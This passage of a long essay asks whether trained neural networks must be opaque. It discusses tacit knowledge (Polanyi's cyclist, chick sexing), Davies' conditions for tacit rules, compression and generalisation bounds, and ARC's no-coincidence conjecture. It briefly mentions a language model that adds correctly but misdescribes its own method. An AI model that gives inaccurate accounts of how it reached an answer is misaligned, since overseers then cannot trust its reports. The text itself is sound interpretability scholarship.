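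People can learn this from the model without following each coin or knowing the programming language. To learn why real cities are segregated, however, researchers need evidence that people's preferences actually work this way. Sullivan calls a lack of such evidence link uncertainty, and argues that it, rather than opacity, is the main obstacle to gaining understanding from models.

Sullivan applies the argument to Deep Patient, a network that researchers trained on the medical records of about 700,000 people. They tested its predictions for 78 conditions, including schizophrenia, and found it more accurate than earlier methods. One of its developers said, "we can build these models, but we don't know how they work". The results still showed that past records can help predict many diseases, but not why a particular item in the records is associated with a disease. Sullivan thinks explaining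 that takes more evidence about the disease rather than a closer look at the network's parameters.

Some knowledge of the network is still necessary. Sullivan grants that understanding is very limited when people know only the inputs and outputs, and mentions a network that told wolves from dogs by the snow in the background. Researchers could not judge whether that network had learned anything about wolves until they found out what it relied on. Reducing link uncertainty can therefore require reducing w-opacity, though it does not require a complete account of the network.

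Duede and Davey ask when an opaque system can provide mathematical knowledge. In the 1970s Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved that four colours are enough to colour any map so that neighbouring regions differ. Their proof required checking 1,834 cases, too many to do by hand, and a computer took over a month to check them. Duede and Davey argue that mathematicians nevertheless know the theorem, because the program did what a mathematician would have done and the people who wrote it understood each step. If the output of a trained network indicated that all 1,834 cases were fine, even a perfect record on earlier cases would give only inductive support, which they do not regard as mathematical knowledge.

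They think mathematicians can know a theorem if an opaque system writes out a proof and a transparent proof-checker, a program that people understand, verifies every step. This holds even if the proof is too long to read.

Mathematicians can also use opaque networks to find conjectures worth proving. In 2021 researchers trained a network to predict one property of knots from several geometric measurements. It succeeded often enough to suggest an unknown connection between the property and the measurements, and the researchers identified which measurements mattered most. The mathematicians among them formed a conjecture, revised it after finding counterexamples, and proved the revised version with an argument that does not depend on the network.

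These successes depend on being able to check the answer without relying on the network. Mathematicians can do this with proofs, but no such test exists for helpfulness.

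## Tacit knowledge and the argument from what we cannot state

People can often do something well without being able to say how. Philosophers call this tacit knowledge. The argument that a network must be opaque if nobody can state the rule for its task is based on this idea. Whether that conclusion follows depends on who cannot state the rule, and why.

### Relying on clues

Polanyi (1962), in *Tacit Knowing*, distinguishes attending to a thing from relying on it while attending to something else. When people first use a stick to feel their way in the dark, they notice it jerking against the hand. With practice they stop noticing the jerks and feel the wall at the far end of the stick. They rely on the jerks as clues and attend to the wall, which is what the clues jointly mean. Polanyi thinks seeing works the same way. Someone looking at an object relies on signals from the eye muscles and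 on things at the edge of view, but attends only to the object.

Polanyi calls clues "unspecifiable" when the person who relies on them cannot say what they are. Skiers may feel in control of every part of the body and still be unable to state the principles by which they keep their balance. Other clues never reach consciousness. In one experiment that Polanyi describes, people learned to silence an unpleasant noise with a muscle twitch too slight for them to feel. The experimenters could follow the twitch by amplifying the muscle's electrical signals a million times. In another, psychologists briefly showed people nonsense syllables and gave them an electric shock after certain ones. People came to expect the shock at the right moments, yet named the wrong syllables when asked. The psychologists knew the right ones because they had chosen them. Somebody else may therefore be able to identify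 a clue that is unspecifiable for the person who relies on it.

Polanyi also thinks that a clue stops working as a clue when we turn our attention to it. Pianists who concentrate on their fingers may be unable to keep playing. This helps explain why performers cannot simply watch themselves and report what they do. An observer doesn't have this problem, because a pianist can play normally while someone else studies the fingers.

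### Riding a bicycle

Polanyi's best-known example is the cyclist, who may have no idea how to keep a bicycle upright, or an entirely wrong idea, and still ride perfectly well. Polanyi (1966), in *The Logic of Tacit Inference*, gives a rule for it. A rider who is tipping over should steer towards the side of the fall, along a curve whose radius is

r ∼ v²/α,

where v is the speed, α is the angle of imbalance and ∼ means "is proportional to".

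The rule follows from elementary mechanics. Riding round a curve of radius r at speed v requires a sideways acceleration of v²/r. A bicycle leaning at a small angle α, in radians, balances when this equals g·α, where g is the acceleration due to gravity, 9.8 metres per second squared. So r = v²/(g·α). At 5 metres per second, a lean of 0.1 radians (just under six degrees) requires a radius of about 26 metres. At half that speed, the same lean requires a radius of about 6 metres.

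Polanyi adds that such knowledge is "ineffectual, unless known tacitly". Nobody can measure the angle, work out the radius and steer along it before hitting the ground. It is easy to run together three claims about cases like this:

- The performer cannot state the rule.
- Nobody can state the rule.
- Learning the statement of the rule does not give anyone the skill.

Riding a bicycle is good evidence that people may be unable to state the rule behind a skill they perform, and that the stated rule may be useless to a learner. But the rule can be stated, since Polanyi states it. Physics Today's *The stability of the bicycle* treats steering into the fall as the usual textbook theory, which engineers had already put into mathematical form. Polanyi grants that detailed studies of how people move can identify parts of a skill, and that someone may find out how cyclists balance. His point is that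 people could ride before anyone had found out.

The formula may not describe what riders do. Most of them believe that they start a turn by turning the handlebars the way they want to go. Gourlay (2005), in *Tacit knowledge*, cites a study of the tracks that wet tyres leave on dry ground, which showed that the front wheel first turns briefly the other way. Gourlay goes too far in concluding that Polanyi was completely wrong about how cyclists keep their balance, because the tracks show how riders begin a turn on purpose, while the formula gives the curve that will correct a fall. Still, a correct formula for balancing does not show that anything in the rider calculates it. Physics Today describes an experimental bicycle that is very stable when pushed and released without a rider.

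The rule that solves a task can differ from the process a person or model uses to perform it. Their own account of how they did it can differ from both, as when a language model adds two numbers correctly but misdescribes its method.

### What an outsider could find out

The sociologist Harry Collins, in *Analysing Tacit Knowledge*, sorts tacit knowledge by what keeps people from stating it. Relational tacit knowledge can go unstated simply because someone is keeping a secret, or because an expert doesn't realise what a beginner needs to hear. *Tacit Knowledge and Its Antonyms* recounts Collins's study of British laboratories that were trying to build a new type of laser. No scientist succeeded using written sources alone, and everyone who succeeded had learned something crucial through personal contact. For example, a certain wire had to be short, and some scientists got this right by copying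 an existing laser, without knowing that the length mattered. An outsider can make such knowledge explicit by asking the right question, or by lengthening the wire to see what happens.

Somatic tacit knowledge is knowledge held in the body, such as how to cycle or type. Skilled typists slow down if they consciously follow the rules they learned as beginners. Collins attributes this to human limits, since a machine could type by explicit rules as fast as any person, and a robot with quick enough reactions might ride a bicycle by Polanyi's formula. He concludes that somatic knowledge can in principle be explained.

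*Tacit Knowledge and Its Antonyms* objects that Collins has confused knowledge of a task with the task itself. A machine that types by rules does not make a typist's knowledge any less tacit. The objection is fair and applies to networks too. A programmer can write a few lines of code for adding hours on a clock face, but someone still has to examine a trained network to find out how it adds them.

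Collective tacit knowledge comes from taking part in a society. According to Collins, a machine can do much of a master baker's work, but it cannot judge how imperfect a loaf can be and still be acceptable. A martial artist could win by hitting the opponent with a baseball bat, but the group sets the standard for right moves, and this would not meet it. Collins thinks nobody can make such knowledge explicit "as far as we can foresee", though he allows that a genius might explain it tomorrow.

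Judging helpfulness seems to require collective knowledge, because what counts as a helpful answer depends on what people expect of one another. Collins doubts that we can state society's standard, but a network that rates answers for helpfulness has fixed parameters, which determine its rating of any answer whether or not society would agree. Someone might therefore work out how the network arrives at its ratings without a theory of what society accepts.

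### Sexing day-old chicks

Hatcheries that supply egg producers want to pick out the male chicks within hours of hatching, before spending money on feeding them. Professionals expose a bump the size of a pinhead inside the chick's vent and look at it for about half a second. They can sort a thousand chicks an hour with over 98% accuracy. Horsey (2002) reports in *The art of chicken sexing* that experts often say they have no idea how they decide.

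In *Sexing Day-Old Chicks*, Biederman and Shiffrar (1987) looked for a rule for telling male chicks from females. Biederman had tried on and off for almost two decades to see the difference in a published set of 18 pictures. The two psychologists watched and interviewed Heimer Carlson, who had sexed 55 million chicks in 50 years, and asked him to circle the important area in each picture. Once they knew where to look, they noticed that the bump in the circled area bulges outwards in males and is flat or concave in females. Carlson agreed when they showed him a sketch.

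To test the rule, they recruited 36 students and faculty members who knew nothing about chick sexing. Everyone sorted the 18 pictures, nine of each sex, without learning which answers were right. Half then spent about a minute reading a sheet that explained, with a few sketches, where to look and what shape to look for. The other half got no instructions. Both groups then sorted the pictures again in a different order, and five professionals sorted them once.

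| Group | First attempt | Second attempt |
|---|---|---|
| Novices who read the sheet | 60.5% | 84% |
| Novices who did not | 59.0% | 54.1% |
| Professionals | 72% | n/a |

The professionals' score is low partly because the pictures overrepresent rare and difficult types. Weighting each type by how common it is brings the professionals to 84.1% and the instructed novices to 89.8%. Biederman and Shiffrar suspect that the pictures were also missing some of what professionals see at work, where they can press on a live chick to make the bump's shape clearer.

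The sheet also changed which pictures the novices got wrong. Across the 18 pictures, the correlation between the novices' accuracy and the professionals' rose from 0.21 to 0.82. All five professionals misjudged one female whose concave bump looked convex in the photograph, as we would expect if they judged by shape.

Polanyi wrote that what students learn when they practise identifying specimens "cannot be put into words, nor even conveyed by pictures". Here, words and sketches conveyed much of it in a minute. None of the professionals remembered seeing such diagrams in their training, in which they sexed live birds and an expert checked the results. But some described males as "round" and females as "pointy", so they had already put parts of the rule into words.

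The experiment did not make the whole skill explicit. Professionals needed about two and a half months to reach 95% accuracy and then years to learn the rare types, in which the difference in shape may not be apparent. The novices never had to handle a bird. The sheet also relied on abilities its readers already had. It described males as looking round "like a ball or watermelon", and readers could already recognise roundness, which a programmer would have had to define in terms of pixels. A rule can thus be explicit enough for a person to understand but not for a computer to run, and people who want to understand a network need only a rule they can understand.

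### Skills without rules

The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus held the stronger view that experts may have no rules to discover. On his account, beginners follow rules, but experts stop using them and respond to the situation as a whole. If so, even a very long list of rules would not describe what experts do. Lowney (2026) explains in *The Rise of the Machine* that Dreyfus claimed computers could never drive cars. His reason was that driving relies on skills nobody could state as the explicit instructions a computer requires, not that driving is too complex.

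Cars now drive themselves through traffic, so the prediction was wrong. The reasoning behind it held up better, because engineers relied heavily on trained networks rather than writing out everything a good driver does. In a sense, such a network does consist of explicit instructions, since a computer carries out its multiplications and additions one by one. But none of those instructions is about pedestrians or gaps in the traffic, and Dreyfus could reply that the network contains no rules about such things either. Researchers can test that claim by looking for features and circuits inside the network, but observations of human experts cannot settle it.

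Lowney gives a more general reason to expect that explanations of networks will fall short. Polanyi held that physics and chemistry alone cannot account for a machine. A complete physical description of a steam engine would not reveal whether it was working or broken, because that depends on what engines are for. Lowney sees the same gap in networks. Descriptions in familiar concepts only approximate what the neurons do and need more and more exceptions, while descriptions of the neurons leave out what their activity means.

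Yet Lowney says that even a sieve is irreducible in this sense, and people understand sieves. Polanyi's example is a watch, in which a spring uncoils under the control of a balance wheel and turns the hands. He writes that understanding a watch means understanding "what it is for and how it works". If a watch can be both irreducible and easy to understand, irreducibility is no reason to think a network must be opaque. Lowney's remark about exceptions raises a more serious worry, because an explanation that needs many exceptions may not describe the computation the network performs. The number needed may well differ between networks.

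### When a network knows a rule tacitly

A network's outputs can fit several rules at once. If all the cats in a set of pictures have pointy ears and slit pupils, and all the dogs have floppy ears and round pupils, a network that sorts them correctly might be using either the ears or the pupils. The philosopher W. V. Quine raised this problem about grammar. He asked how anyone can tell which of the rules that fit people's speech guides it, if the speakers cannot state the rules they follow.

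In 1990 the philosopher Martin Davies proposed three conditions that a system must meet to have tacit knowledge of a rule. Budding (2025), in *What Do Large Language Models Know?*, explains them roughly as follows:

- Semantic description: the system's inputs and outputs stand for something, as "The Eiffel Tower is in" and "Paris" do.
- Causal systematicity: where several inputs and outputs share a pattern, a single mechanism inside the system is responsible for all of them.
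- Syntactic structure: those inputs share a physical property, such as a pattern of activation, that brings the mechanism into play.

The six-parameter network is causally systematic, since ablating the neuron p spoils the answer for every pair in which the first number is larger. A table that stored the answer to each pair separately could give the same outputs, but erasing one entry would spoil only one answer, so the table merely conforms to the rule. Intervening on a system can therefore settle Quine's question in cases where observing its behaviour alone cannot.

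Davies denied that neural networks which represent things by patterns across many neurons meet the condition of syntactic structure. The pattern for "coffee" probably differs between "drinking coffee" and "a cup of coffee". If inputs about coffee share no exact pattern, there may be no single mechanism that handles them all.

Budding replies that an exact match is unnecessary. Language models represent inputs with similar meanings as similar lists of numbers, and this meets Budding's weaker condition if it leads the model to process those inputs in the same way. A network could still process similar inputs differently, so the reply depends on experimental evidence. Budding cites a 2022 study in which Meng and colleagues altered parameters in a language model to change single facts, for example so that it placed the Eiffel Tower in Rome. The changes usually carried over to other wordings of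 the same question and left most unrelated facts unchanged, as one would expect if the model used a shared mechanism for the different wordings.

Budding calls this evidence preliminary. Some edits did not carry over, and some affected facts they should not have. Hase and colleagues later found that editing other parts of the model could work about as well as editing the places where Meng's method had located the facts. A successful edit therefore does not show where a model stores a fact, and the mechanism may be spread over several layers.

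Budding's paper distinguishes two ways in which a network's rule can be tacit, and this distinction is the most useful part of the paper for the question of opacity. The rule may be hard to find, requiring special tools and a lot of interpretation, or the structures that guide the network may have no meaningful description even in principle. Meeting Davies's conditions does not show which is the case, because he requires only the inputs and outputs to have a meaning, not the mechanism that connects them.

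More research may uncover a rule that is merely hard to read off, but a rule with no possible description would make the network essentially opaque. Budding points out that whether a rule can be described depends on the concepts available to the person describing it, since a structure that everyday language cannot capture may be describable in a scientific vocabulary. Anyone who claims that a network's rule has no possible description must therefore show that even concepts not yet invented could not describe it.

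### Testing the argument

The argument from what we cannot state has three premises:

- P1: People train a network for a task because nobody can state the rule for that task.
- P2: Anyone who understood the trained network could state the rule.
- P3: If nobody could state the rule before training, nobody can state it afterwards.

If all three are true, nobody can understand the trained network.

P1 is false of many networks, including those trained to solve Rubik's Cube or to add on a clock face. It is more plausible for recognising faces and for helpfulness, but in those cases it is easy to mistake a rule nobody has stated for one nobody can state. Biederman failed with the chick pictures for two decades, which might have looked like evidence that there was no rule to state.

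P2 assumes that the network follows the rule for the task. Budding describes an image network that correctly labelled pictures of horses because those pictures carried a watermark. The researchers who discovered this could state the rule the network followed, but this did not give them a rule for recognising horses. The network was understandable because it had not learned the task people thought they had trained it to do.

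A defender of the argument could restrict P2 to networks that succeed on nearly every sort of case, including horses without watermarks. Whatever such a network does amounts to a good rule for the task, so a person who understood the network completely could state one. That seems right, as long as P2 requires only that people can state the rule, not that they can use it. An explanation of a network can be correct and complete even if no person could carry it out. Someone who understood a face-recognition network might be no better at recognising faces than before, just as a physicist who knows Polanyi's formula still has to practise on a bicycle.

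For networks that do well at tasks like recognising faces, the argument therefore depends on P3. Before training, people had only examples and their own skill to go on. Afterwards they can also take apart a system that does the task, which they cannot do with a person who is good at recognising faces. Much simpler new evidence was enough for Biederman, who needed an expert to show him where to look. The mathematicians who studied knots got their new conjecture by finding which measurements a trained network relied on.

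Polanyi imagines a physiologist who has mapped everything that happens in the eyes and brain of someone looking at an object, but who still does not see what that person sees. This example does not support P3, because Polanyi grants that the map would have a meaning for the physiologist as a "mechanism of vision", and an explanation of a network only has to describe its mechanism. Polanyi also holds that wholly explicit knowledge is "unthinkable", because people must always rely on tacit understanding to grasp a statement and apply it. This is as true of explanations of watches as of explanations of networks, so it gives no special reason to think that networks are opaque.

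P3 is justified only if there is a reason why a rule would remain impossible to state even when people can inspect a system that follows it. People's earlier inability to state the rule is not such a reason. One possible reason is that the network's structures have no meaningful description in any vocabulary, but neither Polanyi's examples nor Dreyfus's show this. Another is that a description exists but is too long for anyone to follow, as the mathematician John von Neumann suspected of the rule for recognising shapes.

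## The argument that no short description exists

Von Neumann raised this possibility in a 1948 lecture, *The General and Logical Theory of Automata*. He started from Warren McCulloch and Walter Pitts's proof that a finite network of idealised neurons can carry out any behaviour that can be described completely and unambiguously in words. The reverse also holds, since listing a network's connections describes it. A description therefore always exists, and the question is how long it has to be.

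Von Neumann saw no difficulty in describing how to recognise a triangle with straight sides. The description could be extended to triangles with curved sides, triangles with gaps in their sides, and triangles indicated only by shading, but it would get longer with each addition and stay vague about borderline cases. Yet triangles are a tiny part of what he called "visual analogy", people's general ability to see that two shapes are alike. He saw no basis for saying whether a full description of this ability would fill thousands of volumes or millions. The simplest description might be the wiring of the visual part of the brain.

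He offered this only as a possibility, and he still hoped for a new logical theory of very complicated machines. As an argument about trained networks, it needs three premises:

- P4: Some functions have no description much shorter than a mechanism that computes them.
- P5: The functions that networks learn for tasks nobody can specify are of this kind.
- P6: People can understand only what has a short description.

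If all three are true, nobody can understand these networks, and inspecting them would not help, because no statement of a network's rule could be much shorter than the network itself. The argument from tacit knowledge did not include a reason why inspection would fail.

### Most functions have no short description

The Kolmogorov complexity of an object is the length of the shortest program that produces it in a given programming language. A string of a million zeros has low complexity because a one-line program can print it. A record of a million coin flips almost certainly has a complexity of about a million bits, since a program that prints it has to contain it. Switching languages changes the complexity by at most a fixed amount, the length of a program that translates between the two.

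A counting argument shows that P4 is true. Consider functions that answer yes or no to an input of n bits. There are 2ⁿ possible inputs and two possible answers to each, so there are 2^(2ⁿ) functions. For three bits, that makes 8 inputs and 256 functions. A table of all the answers takes 2ⁿ bits. The number of programs more than ten bits shorter than the table is less than

2^(2ⁿ − 10) = 2^(2ⁿ) / 1,024.

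Each program computes at most one function, so fewer than one function in 1,024 has a description that saves more than ten bits.

This tells us little about real networks, because none could compute a typical function of an input as large as a picture. A black-and-white picture of 20 by 20 pixels has 400 bits, so the table for a function of such pictures has 2⁴⁰⁰ entries, or about 10¹²⁰, far more than there are atoms in the observable universe. Any function that a real network computes is a rare exception, because the network's parameters describe it in vastly less space than the table. The function may or may not have an even shorter description.

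No general procedure can calculate Kolmogorov complexity, although any compressed file that reproduces an object gives an upper limit. Failing to find a shorter description of a network therefore does not prove that none exists. The number of parts is also a poor guide to how briefly a network can be described. *On Simplicity and Complexity in the Brave New World of Large-Scale Neuroscience* (2015) includes a simulated network of 5,000 units with 25 million possible connections. The connections followed such a simple pattern that six numbers were enough to track the whole network's activity.

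A network can also have a short description that does not explain how it works. Michael Winer makes this point about AlphaZero in *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* (2026), written for the Alignment Research Center, which looks for mathematical explanations of how networks behave. AlphaZero learned chess and other board games by playing against itself, without human examples. In principle, the rules of the games, the training algorithm and a random seed are enough to reproduce its network exactly, but someone who knew all three would still not know how the network chooses a move. Exhaustive search is also a short description of perfect chess, but it is far too slow to run. P4 and P5 are therefore interesting only if they concern descriptions that people or computers can apply in a reasonable time. Winer suggests that a good account of AlphaZero might be a series of programs, each longer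 than the one before and faster to run.

Conversely, an object can be complex but have little structure. The coin flips take a million bits to describe exactly, but "they're random" covers everything worth knowing about them. Computer scientists call a measure of structure alone "sophistication", which is roughly the length of the shortest program that picks out a set in which the object is typical. Much of the length of a network's description could likewise be arbitrary. Nobody needs to know, for example, which of many equivalent settings the six-parameter network ended up with.

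### What success on new cases implies

A network that does well on a huge number of new cases cannot be storing a table of answers. Suppose a task has 20-bit inputs and one-bit answers, so a table of the right answers takes about 1.05 million bits. A network with 10,000 bits of parameters gets 99% of the answers right. The network and a list of its mistakes are then enough to recover the whole table. An efficient list needs about 85,000 bits, so the two together take about 95,000 bits, an eleventh of the table. A network this small can reach that accuracy only if the right answers follow a pattern that it has captured.

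Researchers also use the connection in the other direction, to prove that a compressible network will generalise. Lotfi, Kuang and colleagues (2024), in *Unlocking Tokens as Data Points for Generalization Bounds on Larger Language Models*, start from a classic result that puts an upper limit on a model's average loss on new cases:

loss on new cases ≤ loss on training cases + Δ · √((C ln 2 + 2 ln C + ln(1/δ)) / 2m).

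Here Δ is the range of possible losses, C is the size of the compressed model in bits, m is the number of training examples, and δ is the probability that the limit fails. The formula works because there are few short models, so it is unlikely that any of them would fit a large set of examples by luck.

For a network that sorts pictures, trained on a million examples, with its error rate as the loss and δ = 0.01, the added term is 0.19 if the network compresses to 100,000 bits. Its error rate on new pictures will then be at most 19 percentage points above its rate in training. If the network compresses only to 10 million bits, the term is 1.86. Since an error rate can't exceed 100%, this bound guarantees nothing, and researchers call it vacuous.

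*Non-Vacuous Generalization Bounds for Large Language Models* (2023) gave the first useful bounds of this kind for language models, and found that larger models had better bounds. It treated each document as one example. That kept m small, so the models had to be compressed so heavily that they produced ungrammatical text. Lotfi and colleagues instead counted each token as an example, using a version of the formula that allows tokens to depend on earlier ones. They also mixed each model's predictions with a little random guessing, which caps the loss.

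This gave a useful bound for LLaMA2-70B, a 70-billion-parameter model that writes good text, when each parameter was stored in two to four bits. At two bits, C is 140 billion. The training data contained 1.2 trillion tokens, so the square root is about 0.2. If losses range over 18 bits, the formula adds about 3.6 bits per token to the training loss, while guessing at random among 32,000 tokens gives a loss of about 15 bits. The bound applies only to new continuations of texts in the training data, not to texts that begin differently.

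Some networks become simpler as they start to generalise. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) describes networks that first memorise their training examples and then, much later, suddenly begin to do well on new ones. Measures of their complexity usually fall at the same time.

A compressed network can still be enormous. At two bits each, 70 billion parameters take up 17.5 gigabytes, as much as 17,500 one-megabyte books, which would take 48 years to read at one a day. Generalisation shows that a network is much shorter than a table of answers, but its shortest usable description could still be anything from a page to a library, so P5 needs other support.

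### Balloons and Go

The neuroscientists Timothy Lillicrap and Konrad Kording try to argue that no short description exists in *What does it mean to understand a neural network?* (2019). They point out that fewer than 100 lines of code can define a network that learns to recognise objects, yet nobody they knew felt they understood how the trained network tells a cat from a dog.

Lillicrap and Kording expect a network with human abilities to be hard or impossible to compress into a small size, because most of what it knows would be particular facts about the world. Adults know, for example, that balloons are made of rubber or foil, that children and clowns often hold them, and that the ones in a famous song are red. No general principle implies these facts, and people know roughly 30,000 categories of object.

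They also compare noughts and crosses with Go. Noughts and crosses has 255,168 possible games, but a player who follows three rules never loses. Go seems to need so many rules that nobody knows the number, and any short list leaves out a great deal that matters. They attribute this partly to the immense number of possible Go games. But the number of cases is a poor guide to how long a rule must be. Children learn one method that adds any pair of hundred-digit numbers, and there are about 10²⁰⁰ such pairs.

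Failed attempts at compression are better evidence. Lillicrap and Kording report that researchers could not readily reduce networks for ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs, to fewer than about 100,000 parameters. Even small networks for recognizing handwritten digits were hard to translate into a form people could read. These results show what the methods of the time could do, but they do not establish how short a description could be.

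The balloon example shows that a complete list of what a network knows would be long, but the way the network uses that knowledge might still have a short description. One account of how a network looks things up might cover a million facts, as it would for a telephone directory. Lillicrap and Kording themselves recommend dividing a description of the training process into compact principles and incompressible data, and someone could try the same division on a trained network. An experiment by Lotfi and colleagues is somewhat encouraging, because as they compressed models more heavily, the models lost memorised facts faster than the ability to recognise structured patterns. This does not show that the two occupy separate parts of a model.

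Lillicrap and Kording have a demanding standard for understanding. They imagine an intermediate language in which programmers could write a powerful image network without training it. Anyone who could do that would certainly understand the network, but people can also understand things they cannot build. Physiologists know how the heart pumps blood, though they cannot make one out of cells. Lillicrap and Kording are also less pessimistic than their examples suggest. They say compactness is necessary for understanding "at least so far", that people may eventually understand a network trained on ImageNet, and that anyone who thinks this impossible might look for a proof.

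### Understanding a system part by part

Nobody can keep a million parts in mind at once. But a million parts could form ten groups, each with ten subgroups, and so on through six levels. To find out what one part does, a person would read six short descriptions, each explaining how ten things work together. A description of the whole system would still be very long. People understand aircraft and large computer programs this way, and no engineer needs to know every part.

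Von Neumann used the same approach at the start of his lecture. He estimated that the human nervous system has about 10¹⁰ neurons. He proposed treating each neuron as a "black box" with known responses, leaving its chemistry to physiologists, and studying how these boxes combine. He added that this works to the extent that the parts are independent.

P6 is therefore false if it means that the whole system must have a short description, but much more plausible if it means that people need a short description at each step. The argument then requires a stronger version of P5, on which a network does not divide into parts that people can describe briefly. There is some reason to suspect this, because gradient descent lowers the loss whether or not the network divides into such parts. Engineers, by contrast, design the parts of an aircraft so that someone working on one can ignore most of what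 happens inside the others.

Lillicrap and Kording give a related reason for doubt. Temperature and pressure summarise a gas well because its atoms are interchangeable and soon lose any trace of their past, whereas each cell in a brain may be unique and carry traces of the animal's whole life. The parameters of a network are not interchangeable either, but nor are the parts of an aircraft, which engineers understand without averaging over them. Researchers can only find out whether a particular network divides into intelligible parts by examining it.

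### Computation without shortcuts

Stephen Wolfram's version of the argument does not depend on length. Wolfram calls a process computationally irreducible if nobody can find out its result much faster than by running every step. A well-known candidate is Rule 30, which acts on a row of cells containing 0 or 1. A cell becomes 1 if exactly one of these is true: its left neighbour is 1, or at least one of the cell itself and its right neighbour is 1. Starting from a single 1, the rule gives

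```
      1
     111
    11001
   1101111
```

and the rows soon look disordered. The rule takes one sentence to state, and Wolfram thinks there is no general shortcut to its millionth row.

Wolfram (2024), in *What's Really Going On in Machine Learning?*, suggests that training finds pieces of irreducible computation that happen to do the job together, much as a builder fits irregular stones into a wall. If so, there may be no general explanation of why each piece has the form it has. This is a serious possibility, but irreducibility alone does not establish it. Rule 30 can be stated in one sentence, so we can understand how it works even though we have to run it to see what it does. Researchers can likewise run a network as often as they like and check whether its intermediate results mean anything, which they could even if the network is irreducible.

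Dan Hendrycks and Laura Hiscott (2025) make a more practical objection in *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability*. They compare networks to other complex systems, such as brains, and doubt that anyone can reduce a terabyte-sized model to an explanation short enough for a person to grasp. They recommend starting from patterns of activity across many neurons rather than from individual neurons and circuits. Their objection is strong against a complete bottom-up account of a large model but weaker against understanding in general, since in recommending this approach they assume that people can find useful descriptions at a higher level.

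Tomaso Poggio, who studies the theory of learning, offers a reason for more optimism. He argues that any function a computer can calculate efficiently is built up from simpler functions, each with only a few inputs. For example, a table showing whether each string of 1,000 bits contains an odd number of ones would have 2¹⁰⁰⁰ entries, but a program can combine the first two bits, combine the result with the third, and so on, in 999 identical steps. Since computers run trained networks efficiently, the functions those networks compute must also break down into small steps.

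This rules out the worst case of the counting argument, in which a function is just a list of unrelated answers. But P5 could still be true, because Poggio's claim limits the size of each step but not the number or variety of steps. Anyone can already break a language model down into single multiplications and additions. Understanding the model requires larger parts that are few enough to study and meaningful to people.

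### The no-coincidence conjecture

The Alignment Research Center (ARC) has tried to state precisely the idea that a network's success must have an explanation. The mathematician Timothy Gowers proposed the informal principle that if an apparently outrageous coincidence happens in mathematics, there is a reason for it. If the digit 3 made up 11% of the decimal expansion of π instead of 10%, mathematicians would expect to find out why. Jacob Hilton of ARC adds that we should expect some coincidences. Ten bits can specify about a thousand possibilities, so if each has a 1% chance of producing a coincidence, about ten will do so by luck.

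Eric Neyman sets out a formal version in the Alignment Research Center's *A computational no-coincidence principle* (2025). It concerns reversible circuits, which are networks of simple logical operations that can all be undone. Each circuit turns one string of 3n bits into another. Here, a circuit avoids zeros if no input ending in n zeros gives an output ending in n zeros.

A circuit that scrambled its inputs at random would almost never avoid zeros. There are 2²ⁿ inputs that end in n zeros, and each has a probability of 2⁻ⁿ of giving an output that does too. The probability that none of them does is about

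(1 − 2⁻ⁿ)^(2²ⁿ) ≈ e^(−2ⁿ).

For n = 10, about 1,024 of these inputs should give such an output, and the probability that none does is less than 1 in 10⁴⁴⁴. Some circuits avoid such outputs for an obvious reason. For example, a circuit that flips every bit turns the final zeros into ones.

The conjecture is that there is a checking program V that receives a circuit and a string of advice about it, and whose running time grows no faster than a fixed power of their size.

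- For every circuit that avoids zeros, there is some advice that makes V accept the circuit, and the length of this advice is at most a fixed power of the circuit's size.
- For 99% of random reversible circuits, no advice makes V accept.

The advice is evidence but need not be a proof, so V may accept some circuits that do not avoid zeros. Changing 99% to 100% would make the conjecture equivalent to NP = coNP, which implies, roughly, that whenever a puzzle in a certain large class has no solution, there is a short proof that it has none. Most computer scientists doubt that NP = coNP, but the conjecture with 99% is much weaker.

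ARC's interest comes from an analogy with trained networks. A network with random parameters almost never achieves a low loss, so by the same reasoning, something in a trained network's structure should explain its low loss.

Even if the conjecture is true, it does not refute the argument from length. Neyman thinks the length of the advice probably needs to be only slightly more than proportional to the size of the circuit. For a network with billions of parameters, that could still mean billions of bits. Such a network would have a reason for its success but, as von Neumann suspected of the brain, no description much shorter than itself. The advice also does not have to make sense to people. ARC wants explanations that computers can use, for instance to estimate how often a model will fail badly, and does not try to make them readable.

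The conjecture remains open. Neyman reports that in experiments with small circuits, the ones that avoided zeros had an obvious structure. *Amplifying the computational no coincidence conjecture* proves that, given one plausible extra assumption, the conjecture implies much stronger versions of itself, so a counterexample to one of those would cast doubt on the original. ARC suspects that if the conjecture is true, the usual axioms of mathematics cannot settle it. ARC formulated the conjecture in 2023. According to the forum version of *A computational no coincidence principle*, ARC had not worked on it directly for some time, even though its wider research plans partly depend on it.

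By late 2025 the Alignment Research Center (ARC) had turned to a more concrete goal, described in *Competing with sampling* (2025): to estimate a network's average output from its structure at least as well as by trying random inputs. ARC conjectures that this is always possible for computations that start from a random input. In December 2026, Hilton, Brownlie and colleagues reported in *On cumulative squared error for mechanistic estimators* that an OpenAI model had disproved a stronger conjecture, that such estimates could always do strictly better than random trials. They consider this only a small setback for their deeper conjectures, and the counterexample does not apply to the weaker conjecture. There is also little positive evidence. Winer wrote for ARC in June 2026 that the group did not fully understand a single non-trivial example of how to identify structure and use it in an estimate.

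Winer also describes an obstacle that would remain even if every network had a short description. Most cryptographers believe that a kind of scrambling called indistinguishability obfuscation is possible. If two programs have the same length and give the same output for every input, nobody with realistic computing power could tell which of them a piece of scrambled code came from. One could be a simple program padded with useless steps and the other a convoluted one, so scrambling can hide the structure that makes the simple program easy to understand. Gradient descent is not designed to scramble anything, but ARC wants to handle the worst case, so it plans to record a network's structure as training adds it instead of trying to recover it all from the finished parameters.

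## An algorithm recovered from a network: modular addition

One of the most thoroughly studied neural networks only adds two numbers modulo 113, as on a clock with 113 hours. For example, 100 plus 20 is 120, which wraps around to 7. Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained this network in *Progress Measures for Grokking via Mechanistic Interpretability*. They worked out from its parameters and activations how it does the addition, and its method differs from the programmer's method of subtracting 113 from sums of 113 or more.

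The network is a one-layer transformer. It reads a, b and an equals sign as three tokens, scores each of the 113 possible answers, and outputs the one with the highest score. The layer has four attention heads, which are separate copies of the attention mechanism, followed by 512 neurons. The network has roughly 225,000 parameters.

The tokens are arbitrary symbols, so nothing in the input indicates that 8 comes after 7. The network turns each token into a list of 128 numbers, called its embedding, which starts out random and changes during training. Nanda and colleagues trained the network on 30% of the 113² = 12,769 possible pairs and tested it on the rest.

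### Adding numbers as angles

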